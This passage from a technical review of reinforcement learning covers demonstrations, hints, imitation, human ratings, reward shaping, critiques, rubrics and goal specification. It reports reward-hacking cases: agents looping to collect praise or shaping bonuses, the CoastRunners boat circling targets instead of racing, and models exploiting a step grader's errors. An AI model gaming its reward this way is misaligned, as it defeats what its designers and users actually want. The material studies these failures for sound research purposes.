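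The resulting skill was fragile. The agent's average score fell to 10,000 when the researchers made it repeat its previous action a quarter of the time, and to 8,400 when they replaced 1% of its actions with random ones. They had the impression that such disturbances also hurt human players, but less. The method worked much less well on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall, for which they found no settings that got the agent through the whole recording. They lacked the resources to repeat the Montezuma run and see how reliable it was. The method also requires restarting from any recorded moment, which is possible in a game but not in a dining room.

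### When every answer in the group is wrong

Language models run into the same difficulty on hard mathematics problems, because GRPO learns nothing from a question when every answer to it fails. For n answers yᵢ to a question x, with rewards rᵢ and leaving out some refinements, the advantages and the update are:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j, \qquad \text{update} \propto \sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

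If every reward is 0, every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0, so the sum is 0. Adding more questions to the batch does not change this.

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, found that this happens often. They gave the model Qwen3-4B-Instruct 32 attempts at each problem in a widely used mathematics training set, and it produced a correct answer to fewer than half of the problems. They then collected problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts, and tried several ways to train it on these without outside help.

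Encouraging the model to explore more didn't work. The researchers added a bonus for spreading probability over more tokens, but the share of hard problems the model could solve at least once in eight attempts was about the same as without it. Meanwhile, the model's token choices grew more random until training could not recover. The researchers also loosened the limit on how far one update can raise the probability of a rare correct answer, with much the same result. The cliff walk suggests that these changes failed because a long solution needs many good steps in a row, and extra randomness at every token makes such a run less likely.

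Another idea was to reward the model for getting at least one of k attempts right, which should encourage it to vary its approach. But if no attempt ever succeeds, the best of k is also a failure. When the model occasionally succeeded, this objective gave some of the credit to wrong answers, which slowed learning further. Results got worse as k increased.

Adding easier problems to the training set, in the hope that the skills would carry over, made the model worse at the hard ones. After training on 256 hard problems alone, the model solved 13.6% of them on a single try. Adding 256 easier problems lowered this to 8.2%, and adding about a thousand lowered it to 2.2%. Qu and colleagues attribute this to *ray interference*, a tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving on problems that already earn rewards, at the expense of the others. They reproduced the effect with one hard problem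 and one easy one. The model learned the hard problem slightly faster when the easy one was closely related, and much more slowly when it was unrelated.

These experiments show that succeeding on easy problems does not substitute for succeeding on the hard one. They mixed easy and hard problems from the start, so they do not rule out a curriculum that moves gradually from easy to hard.

### Starting from part of a human solution

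The method that did help, privileged on-policy exploration (POPE), shows the model the beginning of a correct solution, usually one that a person wrote. For each hard problem, Qu and colleagues tested openings of different lengths and chose the shortest from which the model succeeded at least once. If none worked, they used a random opening of less than a quarter of the solution. The model received the problem, the opening and an instruction to continue from there, and earned a reward only if its final answer was correct. Half of the training problems came with an opening.

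The opening of the human text only gives the model a starting point from which it can reach the reward, much as the recording did in Montezuma's Revenge. The model never trains to reproduce the text. The Atari agent started near the end of the recording and worked backwards, while the language model reads the beginning of the text and has to find the rest.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The hard problems were used in training. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, used here to test whether the skill carries over.

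| Training of Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Hard problems, one try | Hard problems, 16 tries | AIME 2025, one try | HMMT 2025, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Rewards, hard problems | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| Rewards, hard problems, with openings | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Rewards, hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| Rewards, hard and 1,000 easy problems, with openings | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |
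| Imitation of whole solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 24.5 |
| Imitation of openings plus the model's own successful endings | 5.1 | 24.5 | 38.1 | 30.1 |

The openings helped in every comparison, but by very different amounts. On hard problems alone, ordinary reinforcement learning had already raised the single-try rate from 0.6% to 13.6%, and the openings added only two points. Success on these problems was therefore very unlikely for the model at first, but not impossible. The gain over 16 tries was larger, at nearly ten points, so the openings mainly increased the number of different problems the model could solve at all. They made the most difference when the training set also contained many easy problems, as training sets usually do. On AIME in that setting, however, the gain was a negligible 0.1 points.

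Training a model to imitate the same human solutions made it worse, even though the solutions contained the right tactics. Its AIME score fell from 48.1% to 33.9% after it was trained to reproduce them in full. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in style between people's solutions and the model's own reasoning. Long training made the model memorize the solutions, and short training left it unable to write reliably in either style. Models trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning solved almost no more hard problems than models trained by reinforcement learning alone.

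The researchers think practice with an opening helps even when the opening is gone because a reasoning model often goes back over earlier steps. While it continues from the opening, it also practises in places that it could have reached by itself. After that, it only has to reach one of those places instead of finding a whole solution from scratch. To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating or rephrasing anything in the opening. It did better on problems with openings and worse on problems without them, as the explanation predicts.

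All of these results come from one fairly small model and from mathematics. Qu and colleagues also expect openings to fail when the model lacks the knowledge a problem requires, because it could not use what it read.

### Hints that fade away

Several other groups used hints in 2026, and most withdrew them during training. According to the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), the Chinese company Baidu trained a large general model by adding partial outlines of the reasoning to hard questions and revealing less of the outlines as the model improved.

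Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, adjust the length of the hint for each problem. The model always tries without a hint first. If all of those answers fail, the hint grows by one segment of a reference solution in the next round of training, and if any succeeds, it shrinks by one segment. When an answer written with the hint scores higher than every answer written without it, the model is trained to produce that answer from the question alone, because training with the hint included would teach it to rely on hints.

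They also analyze when a hint is worth using. Suppose an unaided attempt succeeds with probability p, and an attempt with a hint, made after all the unaided ones have failed, succeeds with probability s. For a fixed number of attempts, hints make a first success more likely exactly when s is greater than p, so a confusing hint can be worse than no hint.

In a simplified model with only two possible answers, Phan and colleagues prove that the time plain GRPO needs to reach a given pass rate grows at least in proportion to 1/p₀, where p₀ is the initial pass rate. With sufficiently good hints, the time grows only with log(1/p₀). At an initial pass rate of one in a million, 1/p₀ is 1,000,000 and log(1/p₀) is about 14. This result resembles the cliff-walk comparison, and both assume that somebody can supply help that works.

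In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) show the model worked examples of other problems during training. At the start, half of the questions come with two examples, and by the end none do. They tested the method on Q, a terse programming language for financial databases that rarely appears in training text. Ordinary GRPO mostly taught the model to write code that ran, with 89% of its programs valid but only 5.0% passing every test. After training with examples, 81% were valid and 26.3% passed every test.

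In the same study, the examples helped models trained with GRPO in all ten combinations of model and puzzle, though sometimes by little more than a point. With a different training algorithm, they helped on three of the five puzzles and hurt on two. On one of those two, which involves rearranging grids of numbers, accuracy fell from 8.7% to 1.7%. Agashe and colleagues suspect that the examples did not suit that task.

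Even very explicit hints sometimes fail. Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, inserted hints into a model's reasoning wherever it got stuck. The hints started by naming the next goal and, if necessary, went as far as carrying out the next step. The model produced acceptable solutions to 2,130 of 2,500 competition problems, but on the other 370 it ignored or contradicted every hint.

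Short hints are inexpensive to provide if somebody has already solved the problem. Human solutions already exist for most of the problems in mathematics training sets, so using their openings adds almost no expense. Qu and colleagues call it prohibitively expensive to write out the kind of long, exploratory reasoning that a language model produces. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) makes the same point about complete expert demonstrations for agents that carry out long tasks with many actions.

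A second model can write the hints instead of a person. In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this model reads the question, one of the failed answers and a reference solution, and learns to write a hint that addresses the mistake. It still needs the reference solution, so the tactics come from whoever produced that solution.

A learner can sometimes succeed just by persisting. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026) describes a model that looks for details in images. Whenever the model answered wrongly during training, the researchers made it keep looking within the same attempt, with everything it had already seen still available. They told it only that the answer was wrong and suggested no tactics. Between 18% and 29% of the attempts that had failed at first then succeeded, and the share of questions on which every attempt failed fell by about 40% from its initial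 38%. This can work when the answer is somewhere in the image and the model stopped looking too soon, but it helps less when an agent doesn't know what to try next.

### Copying an expert and drifting off course

The oldest way to use demonstrations is *behaviour cloning*, which is supervised learning with the expert's action as the label for each state. It needs no reward and no search. But the demonstrations cover only the states that the expert visited, and a mistake can take the learner outside them. If every demonstration shows the robot carrying glasses upright, none shows what to do after one has tipped over. The learner is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the states in the demonstrations.

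Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how quickly such errors can compound. Let ε be the probability of a mistake on a state that the expert would visit, and T the number of steps. In the worst case, the learner never recovers from its first mistake. A first mistake at step t has a probability of at most ε and spoils the remaining T − t + 1 steps, so the expected number of bad steps is at most:

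$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \frac{\varepsilon\, T(T+1)}{2} \le \varepsilon T^2$$

A learner with a mistake rate of one in a thousand steps would make an average of 0.1 mistakes in a 100-step task if it always recovered at once. If it never recovered, it would spend an average of about five steps going wrong. Doubling the length of the task doubles the first figure and roughly quadruples the second.

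In their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), the learner first trains on ordinary demonstrations. It then does the task itself, and the expert gives the right action for every state it visited, including those it reached by mistake. The learner adds these labels to its data, retrains on everything, and repeats the cycle. After enough rounds, its shortfall relative to the expert is at most about *u*Tε, where *u* is the largest shortfall that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover quickly, *u* is small and the bound grows in proportion to T. If a mistake is irreversible, *u* can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before. DAgger also needs an expert to be available throughout training, whereas ordinary demonstrations can be recorded in advance.

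More recent theory suggests that compounding errors are less inevitable than researchers had thought. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse cloning with the *logarithmic loss*, which penalizes the learner by −log of the probability it gave to the expert's action. They assume that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly and uses the same policy at every step, and that the expert always acts the same way in the same state. The learner's shortfall relative to the expert then grows only in proportion to T, and without further assumptions no method that consults the expert during training can do better. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task after they adjusted the rewards for length.

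The last of those assumptions is demanding for human experts, who rarely do a thing the same way twice. Foster and colleagues show that growth with the square of T can be unavoidable when experts vary their actions. They also accept that cloning is often unstable in practice, and say existing theory is too coarse to explain why.

With language models, the mismatch can appear before the model has made any mistake, because an expert's solution may consist of steps that the model would almost never take. *When All Rollouts Fail* (2026) cites several studies in which training directly on such solutions changed the policy too much at once and made learning unstable. POPE and the backward method for Montezuma's Revenge largely avoid this because they use the demonstration only to set where an attempt starts, and the agent then learns from its own actions. They do not prevent every form of drift.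 The Montezuma agent had spent its 50 billion frames close to one route through the game, and a few random actions could take it somewhere unfamiliar.

### Doing better than the demonstrator

Imitation alone does not train a learner to improve on what it copies. Foster and colleagues measure success by how close the learner comes to the expert, and they allow the expert to be poor. By this measure, a learner that perfectly copies someone who clears tables badly has succeeded, even though it clears them badly too.

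An agent trained with a reward can outperform its demonstrator. The Montezuma agent did so by finding diamonds that the demonstrator had missed. It scored 74,500 points against the demonstrator's 71,500, a small margin, and expert human players still scored far higher. The agent could surpass the single recorded demonstration because it was trained to score points and used the recording only for starting positions.

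The learner in the 2017 maze proof can also overtake its expert without searching from scratch. It can estimate how well the task would turn out if the expert took over after each possible action, then choose the action with the best result. If the expert would have chosen a worse action, the learner has improved on it. In simulations, Sun and colleagues found that such a learner beat its expert by 25% at balancing a pole on a cart, by 5.8% at swinging up a jointed arm and by 5.4% at two-legged walking. On a hopping robot it reached 97% of the expert's performance. On the arm task, the reinforcement learning methods they compared it with often earned no reward within the time limit, and failed to improve in six trials out of ten.

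In these simulations, the experts were other programs that could estimate the long-term outcome of any action as often as the learner queried them. A person can't reliably score every possible move from every half-cleared table, but can often judge a single stack.

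## Expertise: judging and correcting unfinished attempts

The other half of premise 3 is that people can pass on expertise with little effort. Correcting an attempt can take less skill than demonstrating the task, as with the coach who corrects a move without being able to perform it. DAgger needs an expert who knows the right action in every state the learner reaches, but a coach can help by pointing out roughly where an attempt went wrong.

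The learner still has to decide how to change its policy in response to the comment. The right change depends on what the comment means, and even a plain "good" is ambiguous.

### What a rating means

Suppose a person watches a robot clear a table and presses a button for "good" or "bad" after each move. The simplest approach is to treat each press as a reward of +1 or −1 and train the robot to maximize its total reward. But MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) report in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that this often leads to *positive reward cycles*, in which the agent repeats a loop of actions that earns praise without finishing the task.

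TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, treats a rating as a forecast of how well an action will turn out. The learner trains a model to predict the rating that a person would give each action in each state, then takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up the ratings it expects later, so it gains nothing by going in circles to collect more of them. This works if the person has already looked ahead and pressed "good" because the move will help to clear the table. The rating is then an estimate of the action's long-run value, assuming that the robot acts well afterwards.

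Under either approach, the same action in the same state should always get the same rating. COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the method that MacGlashan and colleagues propose, treats a rating as a verdict relative to the learner's current skill. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy π. Let V(s) be the expected return if it follows π from the start. The verdict is the advantage of that one action:

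$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Suppose tipping all the plates into the sink is worth 2, carrying them one at a time is worth 6, and carrying a neat stack is worth 10. While the robot nearly always tips the plates, V is about 2 and carrying one plate deserves feedback of +4. The same action deserves −4 once the robot nearly always carries neat stacks, because V has risen to about 10. As the robot adopts the best action, that action's advantage shrinks to zero, so the trainer can gradually stop praising it.

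MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people rate in this way. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The workers rated each step from −50 to 50 on a scale whose labels included a mild electric shock and treats. The researchers had scripted every move. In the first two runs, some dogs walked straight through the green squares, some took a permitted detour, and others took the best route. In the third run, every dog took the detour.

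The workers' ratings of the first step of that detour depended on what the dog had done before. The median rating was +24 if the dog had crossed the green squares, −23.5 if it had already been taking the detour, and −18 if it had been taking the best route. Opinions varied, and the mean in the first group was only +9.8. Still, the median changed sign for the same step, which contradicts the assumption behind TAMER.

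COACH puts the rating f straight into the policy-gradient update, where α sets the size of the change:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The person's rating replaces the return minus a baseline, so the person estimates how much an action helped, which an ordinary learner needs many attempts to do. If the ratings equal the true advantages, the method converges to a policy that no small change can improve. In practice, trainers can only estimate the learner's policy by watching it.

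The researchers also trained a wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. With COACH, it learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes, or at most about 3,600 decisions. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed on the two that combined several skills, partly because it forgot earlier lessons. In one test, the trainer gave the robot many rapid rewards for staying still near a ball. Later, a single reward for staying still made it move away, because one reward was less than TAMER had learned to predict. Under COACH, any positive rating makes the rated action more likely.

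The robot study shows that expert feedback can take very little effort, but it was a qualitative demonstration. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew which styles of feedback COACH was designed to use.

### Progress rewards and going in circles

Reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate progress, can create the same kind of loop as praise. Suppose a robot stands ten steps from the sink. It gets 10 points for arriving, which ends the attempt, and 1 point for each step that brings it closer. Walking straight there earns 20 points. But if attempts can last 100 steps, the robot can earn 50 points by stepping back and forth, because every second step brings it closer.

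The solution is to charge the robot for moving away. Designers choose a *potential* Φ(s), a number for how promising each state is, and add a bonus for moving from state s to state s′:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward after t steps counts γᵗ times its face value. Over an attempt of T steps, the bonuses add up to:

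$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

All the intermediate terms cancel because each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If designers set Φ to zero wherever an attempt ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the starting state does not depend on the policy. The bonus therefore changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. In tasks that never end, the first term on the right vanishes if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded.

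In the sink example, take γ = 1 and let Φ be minus the distance to the sink. A step closer earns 1 and a step away loses 1, so going back and forth earns nothing. With γ below 1, some loops earn a small positive bonus. But *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that no policy can raise its total return this way, because the bonuses still add up to the same total over the whole attempt. It also cites a 1999 theorem by Ng and colleagues that, among bonuses based on transitions between states, only this form is safe in every environment, apart from simple rescaling of the reward.

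The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not how quickly an agent finds it. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives the example of a grid with lava, where the potential falls with straight-line distance from the goal. Halfway there, the best step forward earns a bonus of at most 0.12. Stepping into the lava earns 0.5, because it ends the attempt and resets the potential from −0.5 to zero. Over a whole attempt, dying and reaching the goal earn the same total bonus, so only the task's own reward distinguishes them. An agent that has not yet found that reward could easily learn from the bonus to step into the lava.

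*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) warns that adding an arbitrary reward can change which policy is best. Human praise rarely has the safe form that avoids this. A person who praised a robot for lifting a plate would have to take back the praise whenever the robot put the plate down, and people who say "good" at the lift often say nothing when it is undone.

An ideal COACH rating is closer to a shaping bonus because it equals the move's advantage. If the move earns no immediate reward and its result is certain, that advantage is γV(s′) − V(s), the shaping bonus with V as the potential. But V rises as the agent improves and falls if it gets worse, so an agent that treated the ratings as reward could return to worse behavior and then earn praise for recovering. COACH avoids this incentive because it uses each rating only to adjust how likely the agent is to repeat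 the action just taken.

One remedy, described in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), is to shrink the added reward over training. The method's inventors developed it after finding that an earlier technique for converting any advice into a potential could still change the best policy. Praise can also be useful without a guarantee that the best policy stays the same. In the racing game Enduro, an agent trained on human labels did better than one trained on the game's score.

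### Learning from written critiques

A rating leaves out what was wrong with an attempt. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, trained language models with written critiques that were available only during training. The finished model had to answer correctly on its first try, with no critique to help. Their first method, self-distillation, has four steps:

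1. The learner attempts a question, and the attempt receives a reward.
2. A critic reads the question and the attempt, and writes a critique of under 200 words.
3. The learner reads the question, its attempt and the critique, and writes a revision, which also receives a reward.
4. Training adjusts the probability that the learner would write that revision after seeing the question alone.

The size and direction of the adjustment depend on the revision's reward minus the average reward of the *first* attempts:

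$$\text{update} \propto \left[R(y_1) - \bar R_0\right] \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x_0)$$

Here x₀ is the question, y₁ is the revision and R̄₀ is the average reward of the first attempts. If one first attempt in eight succeeds and every revision does, each revision gets a weight of 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. GRPO would instead subtract the revisions' own average, giving each a weight of zero, so the learner would learn nothing from excellent critiques.

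The second method, feedback modelling, trains the learner to predict the critique of its own attempt, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. Every word of the critique is a training label, even if the attempt failed. For this part of the training, the learner doesn't have to produce a corrected answer, but it has to represent what was wrong with its attempt.

The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's results on first attempts without critiques. The first five rows give percentages of correct answers, and the last gives a model's ratings of stories from 1 to 10. In the third column, the learner practised revising with critiques but had no special training to carry the benefit over to its first attempts.

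| Task | No further training | Rewards only | Rewards, with practice at revising | Trained to match revisions | Trained to predict critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
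| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Both methods did better than rewards alone on every task, but the gains were largest on puzzles like those used in training and much smaller in mathematics. On AIME, which has only 30 problems, the difference between 4.2% and 5.8% is about half a problem. On Binary Matrix, practice at revising produced almost all of the gain by itself.

Song and colleagues also replaced each critique with a sentence stating whether the learner's answer was correct. Self-distillation then did worse on the logic puzzles and MATH500, so both the content of the critiques and the second try mattered.

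The critiques all came from Qwen3-235B, a model with about 30 times as many parameters as the learner, rather than from people. The critic's instructions included the problem and the attempt but no reference answer, so it had to find the mistakes itself.

Some of its critiques also went well beyond correcting the attempt and gave the solution. When the learner declared a grid puzzle impossible, the critic listed every square on a path to the destination. When the learner added two numbers wrongly at the end of a mathematics problem, the critic gave the right total, which was the answer. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a stronger model's solutions, which are closer to tactics than to expertise. The experiment doesn't show how much of it did, because none of the comparisons trained the learner on that model's own solutions.

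*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the written content, because the same model judged both learners. One learner received only the judge's scores. The other also received critiques of its failed answers, grouped so that it could combine the answers' good parts. On a test of general conversation, the second learner matched the first one's final result in 80 training steps, about 2.2 times as fast. But at each step it wrote a group of revisions as well as a group of answers, so the saving in computation was probably smaller.

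### Grading each step

A person can also locate a mistake without writing anything, by grading each step of an attempt. This addresses a weakness of the basic policy-gradient method, which rewards every step of a successful attempt, including the mistakes. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies of language models in which rewarding individual reasoning steps worked better than rewarding only final answers. It also cites evidence that models can learn to exploit a step grader's errors.

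In *FOSSIL*, McCallum, Parekh and Suglia (2025) compared feedback in words with feedback in numbers under controlled conditions. Their agents learned to find and move objects in a simple grid world from recorded attempts, some containing deliberate mistakes. A program commented whenever the recorded agent did something notable, such as picking up the wrong object or walking into a closed door. Some learners received these comments as sentences and others received them as numbers, equally often.

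The sentences and the numbers helped about equally on new combinations of objects and colours. But in preliminary tests, rewarding only final success worked no better than giving no reward information. The timing of the feedback therefore mattered more than whether it used words. This may not hold for more varied tasks, because the program had complete information about the grid world and filled in sentence templates for a limited set of events.

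### Rubrics as expertise in advance

Experts can't read every attempt in a training run, which may include hundreds of thousands. A *rubric* lets them write down their judgement once, as a checklist that a model then applies to each answer. If criterion k has weight wₖ, and vₖ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 1, an answer that meets only the first and third gets a score of 6/9, or about 0.67. This partial credit lets GRPO learn from a group of answers even when none meets every criterion, as long as their scores differ.

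Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, trained a four-billion-parameter model on 1,000 requests, such as drawing up a schedule. Experts wrote 10 to 40 criteria for each request. On new requests, the share of criteria the model met rose by 15.5 percentage points, to within half a point of a model about 60 times as large without this training. Its scores on two outside tests of following instructions rose by 8.4 and 10.1 points. The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells data written by people, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

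Their account of writing rubrics shows where expertise is needed. One user asked for help with their Spanish while fluently summarizing an economics article in Spanish. A rubric based on the literal request would reward lists of beginners' vocabulary, so the authors first wrote down what the user actually wanted. They also had to check how the judging model applied each criterion. When a rubric required a poem without alliteration, the model flagged "his heart", and they had to define alliteration more precisely.

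Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard used even less expert time. Experts graded about 100 rewritten search queries and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria. Their new reward combined this rubric with a finer automatic measure of the search results. Under the same training recipe, the new reward differed between answers in 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a pass/fail reward. It improved the ranking of useful search results by up to 6.7%, but the rubric accounts for only part of that gain because the automatic measure also changed.

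A rubric can also serve as a critique. In *Experience is the Best Teacher*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tell the learner which criteria its best failed answers missed and ask it to revise those answers. On 500 medical questions, this produced acceptable answers more often than random sampling with the same number of attempts.

### Whether the critic has to be human

Model critics weaken the claim that a learner needs people for expertise. If Qwen3-235B can find a smaller model's mistakes, a developer has little reason to pay people to do it. Song and colleagues' results support the use of rich feedback, but not the need for it to come from people. A stronger critic may also be unnecessary when tools can check the work, since a failed software test or an error message can reveal a good deal about what went wrong.

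The case is weaker when the learner has no stronger critic and no reliable tool. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in their survey of language feedback, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the learner's blind spots. In the work they review, critiques from a separately trained model helped more. If a model makes a mistake because it doesn't know a fact, it can't supply that fact by criticizing itself. The developers of the strongest models can't always turn to a stronger one, so they may still need people who know the subject.

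To isolate the effect of human authorship, *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave the same judging models either their own rubrics or rubrics written by people, and asked them which of two answers was better. The models agreed with human preferences about 27 percentage points more often when they used the human rubrics. Both kinds were checklists, so the gap came from their content. Giving the models more computation to write their rubrics did not close the gap.

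That gap probably overstates the difference on ordinary tasks, because the researchers chose pairs likely to mislead a judge, such as pairs where the worse answer was longer or better formatted. People also supplied both the rubrics and the preferences that defined a correct judgement. However, *RubricRAG* (2026) found a similar weakness in medicine, where generated rubrics captured the general intent of the human ones but missed their detailed clinical criteria.

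Models are getting better at writing rubrics. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) had models draft several rubrics, test them on answers from stronger and weaker models, and then add or remove criteria. The resulting rubrics agreed with expert ones 9% better than those from the best competing automatic method. Training on them gave a model 4.5% better results on a medical test than training on the strongest alternative. No person wrote or edited the rubrics, although the researchers used expert rubrics to measure their quality.

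People and models can also divide the work. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *APTER*, asked experts to define the abilities that matter in a field and built detailed criteria from that framework. Training on these criteria raised average scores by up to 15.9 points in mathematics and 8.0 in medicine. This approach takes far less expert time than writing a rubric for every question, but it is unclear how much quality is lost. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes it as an open question whether rubrics derived from reference answers match experts' rubrics in fields where experts disagree.

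Many requirements that models miss concern what the user wants more than how to achieve it. In one *RubricBench* example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the request doesn't mention them. A model can learn about such needs from text, but people wrote most of that text, and a user may still want something that nobody has written down.

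## Specification: stating a goal that the environment does not contain

Premise 4 is that the environment does not determine the goal, so people must specify it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wrote two sets of instructions for people judging an agent's driving in Enduro, an Atari game in which the player drives a car through heavy traffic. Under the first set, the judges were to favour passing as many cars as possible and staying ahead of them. Under the second, they were to favour keeping level with the other cars. Both tasks take place in the same environment, with the same road, controls and traffic.

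### Why exploring does not reveal the goal

Suppose the agent explores Enduro before anyone has told it the goal, and let D be a complete record of what it did and saw. The probability of any particular record depends on the agent's choices and on how the game responds to them. The agent's choices cannot depend on a goal that it does not know, and the traffic behaves the same way whatever the person wants. D is therefore equally probable under both goals, and Bayes' rule gives:

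$$\frac{\Pr(\text{pass} \mid D)}{\Pr(\text{level} \mid D)} = \frac{\Pr(D \mid \text{pass})}{\Pr(D \mid \text{level})} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{pass})}{\Pr(\text{level})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{pass})}{\Pr(\text{level})}$$

Exploration without a reward provides zero bits of information about the goal, so the odds of each possible goal stay the same however long the learner explores. Even a very sparse reward provides a little information with each attempt, which adds up over many attempts.

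An agent that had trained on many racing games might start by guessing that it should pass the other cars. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) suggests using experience of similar games to infer a "common sense" reward for a new one. The guess would suit most players but not someone who wants to keep level with the other cars, and it would rely on goals that the designers of the earlier games chose. A built-in motive such as curiosity about unfamiliar screens would not help either, because the agent would drive the same way whichever goal the person had.

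*Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) gives an algorithm that separates exploring the environment from learning the goal. The agent first explores with no reward, seeking out unfamiliar situations. It then picks a few of the situations and actions it has recorded, asks a person whether each action was good or bad, and works out a policy from its records without further exploration. The number of questions it needs grows with the length of an attempt and the complexity of the set of possible goals, but does not depend on how complicated the environment is or how close to perfect the policy has to be.

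An agent using this method in Enduro could learn once how cars behave, then serve both people after asking each a few questions. The proof assumes that the right goal is among the candidates the agent considers, and that the person's answers are correct more than half the time by a clear margin.

### Somebody wrote the score

Enduro already contains a goal, because its designers decided what should count as playing well and gave the game a score that rewards passing cars. That score is no use to a person who wants the agent to keep level with other cars, since an agent that maximized it would learn to pass them.

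Games and simulators can contain other traces of their designers' goals. To make sure that agents learned only from human judgements, Christiano and colleagues covered the score display in all seven of their Atari games and the speedometer in Enduro. The standard versions of their simulated robot tasks end an attempt when the robot falls over. That rule gives the agent evidence that falling matters, so they removed it too.

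A ready-made score can also differ from what its users want. OpenAI tested reinforcement learning on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race quickly. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, and still scored 20% more on average than human players. More practice would not have corrected this, because circling scored more than finishing the course in the normal way could.

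DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as reward shaping, meant to guide the agent towards finishing. On this view, the mistake was to add a bonus that changed which policy was best. Similarly, a bonus for stepping towards the sink can make a robot walk back and forth. Whether the points were a bad goal or bad guidance, the missing information was that people wanted the boat to finish the race. Human players rarely need to be told this, since most try to finish any race they enter.

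### Treating a written reward as evidence

Designers cannot foresee every situation, so a reward that worked in their tests may fail elsewhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted, not as the definition of the goal. In the paper's example, an engineer builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on dirt and grass but never thinks about lava. If the robot later meets lava, the value her reward assigns to it is arbitrary, and the robot may drive into it.

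The method assumes that Alice probably chose a reward that produced good behaviour where she tested it. Let w be a possible version of her true goal, written as a list of weights for each kind of terrain, and let w̃ be the weights she actually wrote down. Let φ̃ be the average amount of each terrain that the robot crosses when it follows w̃ in her test area. The probability that w is her true goal is then:

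$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi\right)}{Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

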